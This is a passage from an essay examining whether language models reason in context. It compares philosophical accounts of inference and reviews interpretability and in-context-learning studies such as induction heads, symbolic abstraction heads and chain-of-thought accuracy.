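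To satisfy the condition, a language model would need to have beliefs, take some of them to support others, and control its conclusions enough for people to hold it responsible for them. Boghossian dismisses machines in a sentence, saying that people at best hold the designers, builders or users responsible. Millière and Buckner point out that if models have no beliefs, accounts of this kind rule them out immediately.

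Premise 2 is then true without any test. But Boghossian says he is stipulating the notion that interests him, and he allows that a less demanding one may fit what happens in animals and machines. He excludes animals too, because he doubts they could have done otherwise. Anyone who uses his notion in both premises must therefore say that no crow or chimpanzee is intelligent, which few people believe.

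### Rules that nobody has to consult

In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) want a notion of inference that psychologists can use, so it must cover unconscious inference. They imagine a reader so absorbed in Descartes that she does not notice her front door open and shut. A moment later she finds herself believing that her roommate is home. The roommate is seldom there, and the landlord usually opens the door, but she knows the landlord is abroad. A mere association would have brought the landlord to mind, so she seems to have combined what she heard with what she knew, without being aware of doing so.

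They call the core of such cases a *bare inferential transition*. It is a step from one mental state to another that meets these conditions:

- Both states have parts arranged as words are in a sentence. There is a right way to divide "Bananas are often yellow" into meaningful parts, whereas a photograph of a banana can be cut anywhere.
- A built-in rule leads from the structure of the first state to the structure of the second.
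- No other factor is responsible for the step.

The rule has to be a logical one, which depends on structure and on words like "if" and "not", whatever the subject matter. A system that went from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" by a fixed routine would follow a rule, but it would not infer. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call a rule built-in if, whenever a thought fits the "if" part of the rule, the system produces a thought that fits the "then" part, barring malfunction or interference. The thinker need not represent the rule or approve of it. This avoids Carroll's regress, which starts when Achilles writes the rule down as another premise, because a built-in rule operates without being a premise.

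They also say how to tell an inference from an association. A person who learns that bananas are really red will stop concluding that something is yellow because it is a banana. An association weakens only when the two things repeatedly occur apart, not in response to reasons.

The step from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" is a hard case for this account. It looks like an inference, but no logical rule leads from "red" to "coloured". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that the thinker either has the further thought that whatever is red is coloured, which makes the step an ordinary *modus ponens* (inferring "q" from "if p then q" and "p"), or has merely associated the two ideas. Neither description seems quite right for someone who just sees that a red apple must be coloured. But their reply is testable, because it implies that without the further thought, repeated experience could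 break the link.

To reason in this sense, a language model would need internal states with sentence-like parts and a logical rule that governs the steps between those states. A rule learned in training could apparently qualify, even if it isn't part of the transformer design, because "built-in" here refers to how the system would behave if nothing went wrong.

We cannot tell from answers alone whether the model has such a rule. It may answer correctly because of an association that happens to agree with logic, and its incorrect answers may be performance errors, like the broken speech of a person with aphasia who still knows her language. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that a mind could have a built-in rule but follow it only a small percentage of the time because of systematic errors. Premise 2 therefore depends on what happens inside the network, and Millière and Buckner consider it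 an open question whether the mechanisms researchers have found there qualify.

### Mental rules and mental models

Psychologists disagree about whether people deduce by rules. Martin Braine, David O'Brien and Lance Rips have argued that people apply mental rules of inference, so a deduction gets harder as it takes more steps. In Philip Johnson-Laird's rival theory, people imagine a situation in which the premises are true (a "mental model") and draw a conclusion from it. They then look for another situation in which the premises are true but the conclusion is false. On this theory, a deduction gets harder as more situations fit the premises.

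The theories can make opposite predictions. Suppose A is to the right of B, C is to the left of B, D is in front of C, and E is in front of A. The only layout that fits has C, B and A in a row from left to right, so D is to the left of E. Someone who reasons by rules must first derive that C is to the left of A.

Now suppose that B is to the right of A, C is to the left of B, D is in front of C, and E is in front of B. Two layouts fit, because C could be on either side of A. D is again to the left of E, but this time the premises state that C is to the left of B, so a rule-user doesn't have to derive it. The rule theory predicts that the first problem is harder, while the model theory predicts that the second is. In experiments that Ruth Byrne and Johnson-Laird published in 1989, people did worse on problems of the second kind. Rips replied that those problems contain an irrelevant premise,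 here the one about A, which could have distracted people.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum side with rules and cite a 2012 experiment by Reverberi and colleagues. People saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds, then "p" for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to be aware of it. This primed them for "q". Flashing "q" instead did not prime them for "p", an inference that would have been a fallacy. The result seems to favour rules over mental models, at least for this very simple step. A defender of mental models can say that *modus ponens* is easy because it takes only one imagined situation, in which p and q are both true, but the same situation ought to make the fallacy just as easy.

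If Johnson-Laird is right about harder problems, much human deduction does not consist of bare inferential transitions, and a sceptic can hardly require them of language models. But on both theories, people use a procedure that works on new material. A person who has never heard of tovels or Pim can still apply a rule to tovels, or imagine a green house with Pim in it.

### Procedures that work for any subject

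Nicholas Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, bases his central distinction on this generality. A basic image-recognition network learns to label some pictures "train" and others "cherry". How it should label trains indicates little about how it should label cherries, so training has to fit many separate dispositions into the same weights. Shea calls this content-specific computation. *Modus ponens*, by contrast, works the same way whatever the premises are about. He calls such computation "non-content-specific"; "content-general" is a plainer name.

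Shea wanted to explain some limits of neural networks and how engineers were overcoming them. A basic network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so teaching it something new can destroy what it learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Engineers had begun to add a separate memory of individual episodes. A system can train further on these memories, and if it has seen "hat" paired with "dog" and "dog" paired with "key", it can learn that "hat" goes with "key" without having seen them together. Shea argues that using explicit memories requires content-general computation. He does not think this is better in every way, because a trained disposition gives its answer quickly and with little computation. He thinks human thought combines the two.

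Millière and Buckner use Shea's distinction to say what makes a step inferential, though Shea was not defining reasoning. Their criterion is less strict than Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's definition, which also requires the states to be sentence-like and the rule to be logical. A procedure that alphabetises any list is content-general but is not a rule of logic. The same is true of a procedure that starts from any name in a prompt, finds the house linked to it and then finds the colour linked to the house.

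One difficulty is that whether a network counts as content-general depends on the level of description. At the level of arithmetic, every neural network is content-general, including one that labels pictures, because it multiplies numbers by weights and adds them up in the same way whatever the input is about. The physics of the chip is content-general too. Shea replies that the relevant level is the patterns of activity across each layer, because training shapes the network to do its task by transforming those patterns. At that level, the picture network treats trains and cherries differently.

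To satisfy this account, a language model must handle Pim and Orrin House with the same procedure it uses for people and places it read about in training. It needs no such procedure to complete "Curiosity killed the" with "cat". A model could use the procedure for some tasks and not for others, as people do. Generality seems to come in degrees. A procedure might work for any invented name but fail if the names are strings of digits. Shea's distinction leaves open how wide the range has to be before a model counts as reasoning, so people could agree about everything the model does and still disagree about whether it reasons.

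### A lower bound that includes animals

In 2019, the philosopher Cameron Buckner proposed an even more inclusive account, which Millière and Buckner describe as a "lower bound" for inference. He meant it to cover flexible thinking in animals without language. On this account, an animal can reason by using rich representations, such as mental maps, to judge how similar a situation is to others, and by following rules of thumb that work well in its environment. The account does not require sentence-like states or strictly logical rules for reasoning.

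Boghossian discusses two examples from the philosopher Hilary Kornblith that show where such a bound might lie. A frog will snap at a pellet rolled past it as if it were a fly, and it never learns from the mistake. A piping plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, but stops doing this for a particular animal that has proved harmless. Kornblith concludes that the plover reasons, because it combines what it perceives with what it has stored, and one representation leads to another on the basis of their content. Boghossian objects that this is equally true of the depressive.

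Buckner can answer the objection because his bound requires more than sensitivity to content. In Millière and Buckner's version for language models, generalisable procedures that are sensitive to structure must guide the steps from one internal state to the next, and activating memorised input-output pairs is not enough. The depressive's habit fails this requirement because it does not generalise. A model that had memorised answers to similar puzzles would also fail, but one that placed Pim correctly in a learned map of residents and houses might pass, even if it used nothing like a rule of logic.

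On this account, the common complaint that language models only match patterns is ambiguous. Pattern matching can mean recall, which is incompatible with reasoning, or it can mean judging similarity between structured representations in a way that carries over to new cases, which is one way to reason. A sceptic who accepts that plovers reason therefore has to show that language models match patterns only by recall, or only interpolate between very similar examples.

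### Simulated and apparent reasoning

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, go further and put no condition on the inner process. They take reasoning to be solving problems or finding out something new through one's "own intellectual capacity", and say it can be purely behavioural. A reasoning model imitates a person thinking aloud, builds on its own text and corrects some of its mistakes. Kempt and Lavie point out that children also learn to reason by imitating others, and that adults rely on shortcuts whose principles they do not fully grasp.

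Simulating reasoning may amount to reasoning, just as simulating addition gives a real sum. This isn't true of every process, since a simulated storm produces no real rain. Kempt and Lavie also claim less than their title suggests. They count simulated reasoning as only part of what people do when they reason, and they describe it as brittle and short on common sense, with one wrong step often spoiling everything after it.

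Block's lookup machine is a hard case for Kempt and Lavie's account. It could solve any problem someone could pose in an hour's conversation, and its replies would be new to the person who asked. Kempt and Lavie can exclude it by saying that it does not rely on its "own" intellectual capacity, because its programmers did the work. But this is a claim about how the machine produces its answers, so the account would no longer be purely behavioural. If they include the machine, their standard for reasoning becomes so low that Block's argument applies to it, and a system could reason without being intelligent.

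Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, reach the opposite conclusion about similar output. They focus on abduction, which means inferring a cause that would explain an effect, such as inferring from a wet lawn that it rained in the night. Weak abduction involves only coming up with a plausible explanation, while strong abduction involves comparing several and accepting the best.

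One example from Floridi and colleagues is a riddle in which Alice finds Bob unconscious on the kitchen floor beside a spilt cup of coffee. The model's answer is that he probably slipped on the coffee, but may have fainted and dropped the cup. Floridi and colleagues say that this looks like weak abduction and an attempt at strong abduction, but that the model has only reproduced the form of human explanations from its training data. They describe it as having a "stochastic core" and an abductive appearance, and say that it has no grasp of truth and cannot check its explanation against the world.

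The randomness in that core cannot be why models fail to reason. Software can be set to choose the most probable token every time, which makes the choice deterministic, and nobody thinks a model starts to reason when a user changes this setting. Floridi and colleagues themselves note that whether a process is stochastic can depend on the level of description. If Jones decides whether to wear a suit by tossing a coin each morning, his clothes look random to his coworkers but not to anyone who has seen the coin.

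Their case therefore depends on the claims that models lack a grasp of truth and that they only reproduce familiar patterns. Kempt and Lavie largely agree with the first claim, since they also deny that models understand what they write, but they do not think reasoning requires such understanding. No experiment can settle that disagreement, because both sides could accept the same results and still use the word "reasoning" differently.

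The claim about familiar patterns is empirical. Floridi and colleagues expect models to fail when a puzzle has a twist unlike anything in their training data, and they say that models propose explanations without testing them. Kempt and Lavie say that reasoning models can test and revise their own steps. The examples in the 2025 paper do not help decide between these views. Bob's fall is a familiar kind of story, and the answer to another example, about why a car might not start on a cold morning, appears in many texts, so a model could answer both by recall or by reasoning.

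### Language models as Markov kernels

Højer expresses the idea of a stochastic core mathematically. In a Markov process, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. For a language model, the present state is the context, and the fixed map from contexts to next-token probabilities is called the kernel.

Højer takes reasoning to be thinking about something logically and systematically, and proposes two measures of how closely a kernel approximates this. One is *transformation invariance*: the model's predictions should hardly change when the prompt is altered in ways that preserve its logic, such as giving Pim and Orrin House other names. Højer measures the change in predictions by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities.

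Suppose that a model gives "green" a probability of 0.9 and "blue" 0.1, and that these become 0.6 and 0.4 when someone changes the names. The distance is

½ × (|0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4|) = ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3

A model is approximately invariant if this distance stays below a small limit, ε, for every change of the relevant kind. For this model, ε must be at least 0.3, so names that should not matter make a considerable difference.

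*Inferential invariance* requires that if a conclusion follows from the prompt by some rule, such as *modus ponens*, the model gives it a probability of at least 1 − δ, even after harmless changes to the prompt. In the example, δ would be 0.1 with the original names and 0.4 with the new ones. Since the condition has to hold for both versions, δ would have to be 0.4.

Both measures are necessary. A model that always split its probability evenly between "green" and "blue" would have a perfect ε of 0 but a δ of 0.5, because it would only be guessing. Swapping "green" and "blue" throughout a prompt preserves its logic but should change the answer, so a tester measuring ε has to swap the answers back before comparing the probabilities.

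Højer reports no values for either measure but plans to study both in small models trained on artificial data. His argument that language models do not reason is instead that training does not directly reward invariance, so their consistency is not guaranteed. He would prefer to drop the word "reasoning" and say that models perform "inference" in the statistician's sense of generalising from a sample.

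Being a Markov kernel does not rule out reasoning, though, because the description fits any system with finitely many states whose present state fixes the probabilities of the next. That includes an ordinary computer running a theorem-proving program. Its memory has finitely many possible contents, and the contents at one step determine the contents at the next, so every probability is 0 or 1. If the program has no bugs, it is logical and systematic, because it applies *modus ponens* correctly every time, whatever the names are, and both ε and δ are 0 for the problems it can handle.

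The same may be true of people, if a finite description of a person's brain and surroundings can capture everything that affects what she does next. A Markov process can keep its premises until it reaches a conclusion, even though mathematicians call such processes "memoryless", because the premises are part of its present state. When a language model answers the question about Pim, the rule and the facts are still in its context.

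The description also does not distinguish content-specific from content-general procedures, since it leaves out the steps between input and output. The invariance measures are more useful than the argument they accompany. When only the names change, a large ε is evidence that the model is not using a content-general procedure, or is not using one reliably, while a small ε is evidence that it is using one, provided that the names and the problems are new to it.

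Højer's demand for a guarantee is harder to accept because, taken strictly, it requires ε and δ to be exactly 0, which people do not achieve either. If reasoning allows some error, someone has to say how much, and then measure language models and people on the same problems.

### Definition or evidence

The accounts do not form a series in which each adds a condition to the one before. A theorem prover makes bare inferential transitions, or something very like them, but does not take its premises to support its conclusions. A person who expects rain because the sky is dark meets the taking condition without following a rule of deductive logic. The important question for premise 2 is whether an account excludes language models in advance.

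Some requirements on reasoning make premise 2, the claim that language models lack in-context reasoning, true by definition. The taking condition is one, and requirements to grasp truth or to guarantee consistency are others. A sceptic who relies on one of these learns nothing about language models by establishing premise 2, and must then defend the claim that intelligence requires the same thing. A purely behavioural account makes premise 2 false as soon as models answer new questions correctly, as they did in the Wikidata experiment. Premise 2 is a substantive claim about language models only on the accounts in between, which require a certain kind of process and leave open whether models have it.

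| Account | Must take premises to support conclusion, or understand them | Needs sentence-like states | Needs logical rules | Must generalise to new content | Premise 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking condition | Yes | No | No | No | True by definition |
| Grasp of truth (Floridi and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | Yes | True by definition, though the claim about familiar patterns is open to evidence |
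| Guaranteed consistency (Højer) | No | No | Yes, in effect | Yes | True by definition if the guarantee is strict, otherwise open to measurement |
| Bare inferential transitions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Left to evidence, mainly about internal mechanisms |
| Content-general computation | No | No | No | Yes | Left to evidence about mechanisms and new content |
| Lower bound for animals | No | No | No | Yes, beyond memorised cases | Left to evidence about mechanisms and new content |
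| Problem-solving behaviour (Kempt and Lavie) | No | No | No | No | False, given what models already do |

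## What models learn and apply from the prompt alone

Language models can learn a task from a handful of examples in the prompt, which at least looks like in-context reasoning. Researchers took notice of this with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). OpenAI had not trained it specifically for arithmetic, but with some solved sums in the prompt it got all the two-digit additions right and about 80% of the three-digit ones. Memorization cannot explain much of this, since a search of the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions found only 17.

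Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 was learning new tasks from the prompt or recognising tasks it had already learned in training. Even if models only recognise tasks, premise 2, the claim that language models lack in-context reasoning, does not follow. A student who looks at two solved problems, recognises long division and then divides two new numbers has not learned a new method, but she still has to work out the answer. Selecting a familiar task rules out reasoning only if the model selects something like a list of answers. If it selects a procedure and applies it to new material, whether it is reasoning depends on what sort of procedure that is.

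### How examples could change the answer

Each layer of a transformer has several attention mechanisms, called heads, that run in parallel, and training can give them different functions. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, describes induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Suppose a prompt contains "Pim Orrin" and later "Pim" again. A head in an earlier layer has already added information about the preceding word to the numbers that represent each word, so the numbers for "Orrin" record that it came after "Pim". At the second "Pim", an induction head uses this information to locate "Orrin" and makes it more probable as the next word.

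An induction head works for almost any word, but it only copies text from earlier in the prompt. Given the pairs 3→6 and 5→10, a model cannot work out what should follow 7 by literal copying.

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues offered a broader theory in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). To predict text well, a model has to work out what kind of document it is reading, and the examples in a prompt are evidence about this. On their account, the model behaves as if it starts with a probability for each task it knows and updates them all with each example. They proved that, under simplified assumptions, an ideal predictor would do this, and they found similar behaviour in small networks trained on artificial text.

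Suppose that a model knows two rules, "double it" with a prior probability of 0.2 and "add three" with a prior of 0.8, and that 1% of examples contain an error. The pair 3→6 fits both rules equally well, so the probabilities stay at 0.2 and 0.8. The pair 5→10 fits only "double it". If "add three" were the rule, the answer should have been 8, and 10 could only be an error. Assume for simplicity that any such error would produce 10. Then Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of "double it":

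(0.2 × 0.99) / (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.198 / 0.206 ≈ 0.96

The model should now answer 14 when given 7, although it initially strongly favoured "add three", which gives 10. A further pair, 4→8, would raise the probability of "double it" to about 0.9996. If errors could produce many different wrong numbers, the 10 in the earlier example would be even less likely under "add three", and the model should switch to "double it" with more confidence.

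No number of examples could lead this model to the rule "triple it", because a rule with a prior of zero stays at zero. In this sense, the model selects a rule rather than learning one. But selecting becomes hard to distinguish from learning once the model can combine rules. If it gives a small prior to every combination of simple operations, such as "double it, then add three, then reverse the digits", it can choose from unlimited rules, most of which nobody has written down. Using examples to select one of these is very close to what people call working out a rule.

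The theory also predicts answers without describing how models compute them. One proposal is that models imitate gradient descent, the training method that repeatedly adjusts numbers in whatever direction reduces the error. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed that a simplified attention layer can compute the result of one such adjustment during a forward pass, without changing the transformer's own weights.

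The same two pairs can illustrate this. Take a tiny model that multiplies its input by a number w, which starts at 0, and measure its error by half the sum of the squared mistakes. One step of gradient descent on 3→6 and 5→10, with step size η, gives

w = η × (3 × 6 + 5 × 10) = 68η

With η = 1/34, w becomes 2, so the prediction for 7 is 14. The prediction can also be written as

1/34 × [6 × (3 × 7) + 10 × (5 × 7)] = 476/34 = 14

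In this form it is a weighted sum of the example answers, 6 and 10, where each weight comes from multiplying the example's input by the new input. Attention can compute such sums. The step size here happens to fit both examples exactly, but a transformer would have to learn a suitable one during training.

This is more like learning than selection, because w could just as easily come out as 2.7. It has limits, since a model that only multiplies can never learn "add three". The best evidence for the proposal comes from small transformers trained on problems like this one, and it may not carry over to language models. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, found that the order of the examples affects in-context learning in a pretrained model differently than it affects gradient descent.

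*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that when a prompt contains examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, a small set of attention heads in a pretrained model produces a pattern of activity that represents the task. Todd and colleagues averaged this activity over many prompts and added the result to the model's activity on a prompt with no examples. The model then often gave opposites. This fits the idea that examples select a task, but knowing where the model represents the task doesn't explain how it finds a word's opposite.

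### Examples with wrong answers

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues tested whether wrong examples in a prompt mislead models, which they should do if models learn from examples. They gave 12 models, including GPT-3, examples of classification and multiple-choice tasks from 26 datasets, and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Accuracy usually fell by no more than five percentage points. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing which labels were available, what sort of text to expect and how to format an answer.

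The Bayesian account suggests a milder reading of this result than that of the many people who take it as proof that models ignore what the examples teach. Suppose a model is classifying film reviews as positive or negative and considers two rules, the normal one and one with the labels reversed. If eight of sixteen random labels are right and eight are wrong, the labels are equally probable under both rules, so even a perfect Bayesian would keep using the normal one.

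Reversing all the labels is a better test. An ideal Bayesian who starts with a probability of only 0.001 for the reversed rule, and assumes a 1% error rate as before, would raise it to about 0.91 after two reversed labels. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2023) reports that small models mostly kept to the usual meaning of the labels, while the largest ones followed the reversed examples and scored well below 50% against the true labels. So the earlier finding does not show that models in general cannot learn a relationship from the prompt. But even the large models needed far more evidence than an ideal Bayesian would, and some of their answers still followed the usual meaning.

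Adrian de Wynter (2025) argues in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense. He also ran a large set of experiments that accounted for memorised answers, the wording of prompts and differences between the examples and the test questions. With enough examples, the choice of model and the phrasing of the prompt made little difference. But accuracy varied considerably between formally similar tasks, and it fell when the test questions differed from the examples. He concludes that in-context learning is effective but generalises poorly to new tasks. This is a difficulty for the view that models learn a rule in its general form, because a model that had done so should do about equally well on problems that share that form.

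### An alphabet in a different order

Researchers have debated how to interpret this kind of unevenness in letter-string analogies. For example, if "f g h" changes to "f g i", then "r s t" should change to "r s u". In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) gave GPT-3 such problems, along with number patterns and analogies between stories, and found that it matched or outperformed university students on most of them.

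Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that GPT-3 was relying on familiarity with the alphabet. They gave people, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same kind of problem with a new alphabet written out in the prompt. If "b" and "u" trade places, for example, "b" comes after "t", so "r s t" should now change to "r s b". They also tried alphabets made of symbols. People did about as well as before on the simple problems, while the models' accuracy dropped sharply. The contrast was weaker on harder problems, because people struggled too.

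Changing the alphabet changes a problem's content but not its logic, so it in effect tests the transformation invariance that Højer asks for. The models failed this test. Webb and his co-authors replied that the new problems also require counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models were known to do badly. When Webb's team let GPT-4 write and run short programs, it could keep track of the positions and solved the problems about as well as people did.

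The reply shows that GPT-4 could work out what the problem required, since it had to write a program that did it, but not that it could solve such problems unaided. Lewis and Mitchell had claimed only that its ability was less general than a person's. Both sides can be right if GPT-4 could find the abstract rule but was poor at one of the operations needed to apply it. Accuracy alone could not have settled this, because a model that finds the rule but miscounts may give the same wrong answer as one that never inferred one. All three models date from 2023 or earlier.

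### Rules that work for any word

Researchers can avoid that ambiguity by looking inside a model. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did so with an even simpler kind of analogy. Their prompts contained two examples with three randomly chosen words each, followed by an incomplete third:

> lamp river lamp
> coin moss coin
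> tree shoe

Here the pattern is ABA, so the answer is "tree". Other prompts used the pattern ABB. Gary Marcus and colleagues used patterns of this kind in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old infants learn abstract rules. The words in the prompts are random, so associations between them don't help. Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, got 95% of 2,000 such prompts right.

Yang and colleagues found that three groups of heads carry out the task in sequence. In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the words within each example and mark the last one as an A or a B. In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" work like ordinary induction heads, but on these marks instead of words, and predict that an A comes next. In the late layers, "retrieval heads" look up which word is the A in the unfinished example and output "tree".

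The evidence comes from experiments that transplanted activity from one prompt into another. The second prompt starts "river lamp lamp" and "moss coin coin". Its examples end in the same words as those in the prompt above, "lamp" and "coin", but these words now have the role of B. When activity from the second prompt replaced the activity of the relevant heads in the first, the model tended towards "shoe", the answer that the ABB pattern would give. Since the final words were the same, the transplanted activity must have carried information about their role. Disabling the most important heads of any one group quickly brought the probability of the correct answer close to zero. Disabling less important heads in the same layers had a comparable effect only when nearly every head in the model was disabled.

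The symbolic induction heads overlap very little with ordinary induction heads (a correlation of 0.13), but they are largely the same heads that produce function vectors (0.82). In this task, then, the function vector seems to represent which role comes next. If so, the examples select a variable rather than a stored answer, and the model then fills in that variable with a new word.

The transplant experiments used only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly, so they do not explain its mistakes. The marks for A and B also retained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why a problem's subject matter affects how well models reason, as it does with people.

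A high score does not guarantee that a network has such a mechanism. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. They changed each network's internal record of a word's role from A to B or the reverse, and measured the flip rate, which is how often the network's answer changed to fit the other pattern. A high flip rate means that the network relies on an abstract role.

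In one experiment they varied how many words always had the same role during training. When every word did, a network could succeed by memorising which words were As and which were Bs. All the networks got nearly full marks on new problems of the kind they had trained on, but the flip rate fell from 98% when no words had fixed roles to almost zero when all of them did. Networks with a vocabulary of only 100 words and fixed roles also failed when the roles were reversed, while networks with larger vocabularies coped. In general, more varied training led to more abstract processing:

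| What varied in training | Less variety | Flip rate | More variety | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 words | 0% | 500 words or more | near 100% |
| Number of rules (vocabulary of 100) | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

Language models learn from far more varied text than this, so it is plausible that they would acquire abstract mechanisms. But Li and Webb reproduced only part of what the earlier study had found in Llama. Their networks developed the heads that identify the rule but applied it differently, without symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Taylor Webb also co-wrote both the Llama study and the disputed work on analogies, so confirmation by other groups would be valuable.

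### Following links and drawing conclusions

Repeating a pattern is still simpler than solving the two-hop puzzle about Pim. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied a task with the same structure as that puzzle. Their prompts were short programs with lines such as "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j", and the last line asked for the value of one variable. The network had to follow up to four links and ignore other chains that led to different numbers. They trained the network, a transformer with 37.8 million weights, only on 450,000 of these programs, so the study shows what the design can learn, not what any chatbot does.

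At first the network learned only that the answer was a digit, and got about 12% right. Its accuracy then jumped to 56%, because it had learned that the number in one of the first two lines is often the answer. Much later its accuracy jumped again, eventually exceeding 99.9% on programs it had not seen.

At that point Wu and colleagues could trace the correct number along the chain. They changed "2" to another digit and transplanted the resulting activity one place at a time. In the middle layers, the places that mattered were the ends of the lines in the chain, one after another, as expected if the network was following the links. The same head took part in more than one link. The network also kept variable names and numbers in separate parts of its activity. When the researchers exchanged only one part, the answer changed as predicted 92% of the time for numbers and 87% for names.

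However, the network still used its shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, it mostly took the number directly from there, and it used the general mechanism when that would have been wrong. So even one small network doing one task may both reason and use shortcuts. The test programs came from the same generator as the training programs and never had more than four links, so the near-perfect score is no evidence that the mechanism would work on longer chains.

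In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) studied how GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 345 million weights, completes syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". To answer correctly, the model must give C a higher probability than B. Early layers favour B because it follows "All A are" in the first premise. Several induction heads then detect that B occurs twice, one head in the twelfth of 24 layers suppresses B, and other heads carry information about the terms to the end of the prompt, where C becomes more probable than B.

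Kim and colleagues found this circuit using letters, and it remained necessary when they replaced the letters with words. With words, however, additional heads that carry knowledge about the world also influenced the answer, including in syllogisms with false premises such as "All people are blond". Kim and colleagues found similar patterns in other model families, including Llama and Qwen, with more heads involved in larger models. They conclude that models learn mechanisms that carry over between subjects but do not amount to abstract logical primitives.

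Even the first half of that conclusion may be too strong. "All A are B" would also be a valid completion, since it repeats a premise, so the test measures a preference for the new conclusion over the old statement. A procedure that avoids whichever term occurs twice would fail on "All A are B. All C are B", because it would wrongly conclude that all A are C. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for the valid forms of syllogism on which GPT-2 reached at least 60% accuracy, a low bar for a choice between two words. Without a comparable study of invalid forms, it is hard to say whether the circuit identifies what follows from the premises or only avoids the repeated word.

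### Which accounts of reasoning the mechanisms satisfy

If premise 2 means that language models have no in-context reasoning at all, the Llama study refutes it on the account that requires content-general computation. The same heads handle arbitrary words, and they mainly pass along a word's role. This account sets no minimum difficulty, so a sceptic can object that completing ABA patterns is too easy to count as reasoning only by adding a requirement. The procedure also meets Buckner's lower bound for inference, because it is sensitive to structure and does more than activate memorised pairs.

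There is weaker evidence that models make what Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call bare inferential transitions, which require sentence-like states and a built-in logical rule. Wu's network comes closest. It represents names and numbers separately, somewhat like the parts of a sentence, and if its programs are read as equations, the step from "w = j" and "j = 2" to "w = 2" follows a rule of logic. But Wu's network is not a language model, and the circuit in GPT-2, which is one, falls short for the reasons above. Interference from world knowledge does not necessarily disqualify the circuit, since Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow a built-in rule to coexist with frequent errors, but we lack evidence that its rule is a logical one.

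None of this would persuade someone who accepts Boghossian's taking condition or Højer's strict demand for guaranteed consistency, since both rule out language models by definition.

### Finding a rule and stating it

People who have worked out a rule from examples can usually state it, but many language models applied such rules less accurately when they tried to reason in writing first. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models 8,594 problems from nine datasets in which a definite rule connects inputs to outputs. The tasks included transforming grids of symbols, translating commands into an invented language and changing lists of numbers. Each model answered either immediately or after writing a chain of thought. Immediate answers scored 5.1 percentage points higher on average, a relative gain of 20%, which implies scores of roughly 30% and 25%. Scores were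 lower still with more elaborate ways of prompting models to reason in writing.

Chain of thought lowered accuracy partly by putting text between the examples and the answer. In one experiment, the models had to recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering, which added text but no reasoning. Accuracy generally fell as this text got longer. When the researchers instead moved a model's own chain of thought to the start of the prompt, ahead of the examples, accuracy improved considerably but stayed below that of immediate answers. On two datasets, the meaningless text lowered accuracy less than the chain of thought did, so the content of the chain of thought must also have reduced accuracy.

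Zheng and colleagues then tested separately whether models could state the rule and whether they could apply it when told what it was. The models were better at applying it. On MiniSCAN, where models translate phrases into an invented language, they succeeded at both steps only 5.3% of the time but gave the right final answer 16.7% of the time with a chain of thought, so in many cases they stated a wrong rule and then answered correctly. Some of the correct answers given after a chain of thought followed a wrong rule, but the model could also answer correctly without the chain of thought. Such cases were 3.6 times as common on MiniSCAN, and 7.5 times as common on the lists of numbers, as cases where the stated rule was right but the model could not answer correctly without the chain of thought.

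These results count against the idea that the reasoning happens in the written text, at least for problems of this type. They count less clearly against reasoning itself, since people follow the grammar of their native language without being able to state most of its rules. In the forward pass, the model found a usable regularity that it could not put into words. Accuracy cannot show whether this was a general procedure or a rough similarity to the examples, and with average scores around 30%, it was often not the right regularity.

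Reasoning models narrowed the gap without clearly closing it. Zheng and colleagues tested three of them on three datasets. The fairest comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model it was built on. R1 averaged 26.8% after long chains of thought, compared with 26.5% for V3 when it answered immediately. R1 did better on visual patterns (27.6% against 21.1%) and worse at translating sentences into a formal notation (24.0% against 30.8%). Reasoning models have since become far better at grid puzzles like these, so the "curse" describes the models of that period and may not be a lasting feature of written reasoning.

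### A grammar in the prompt

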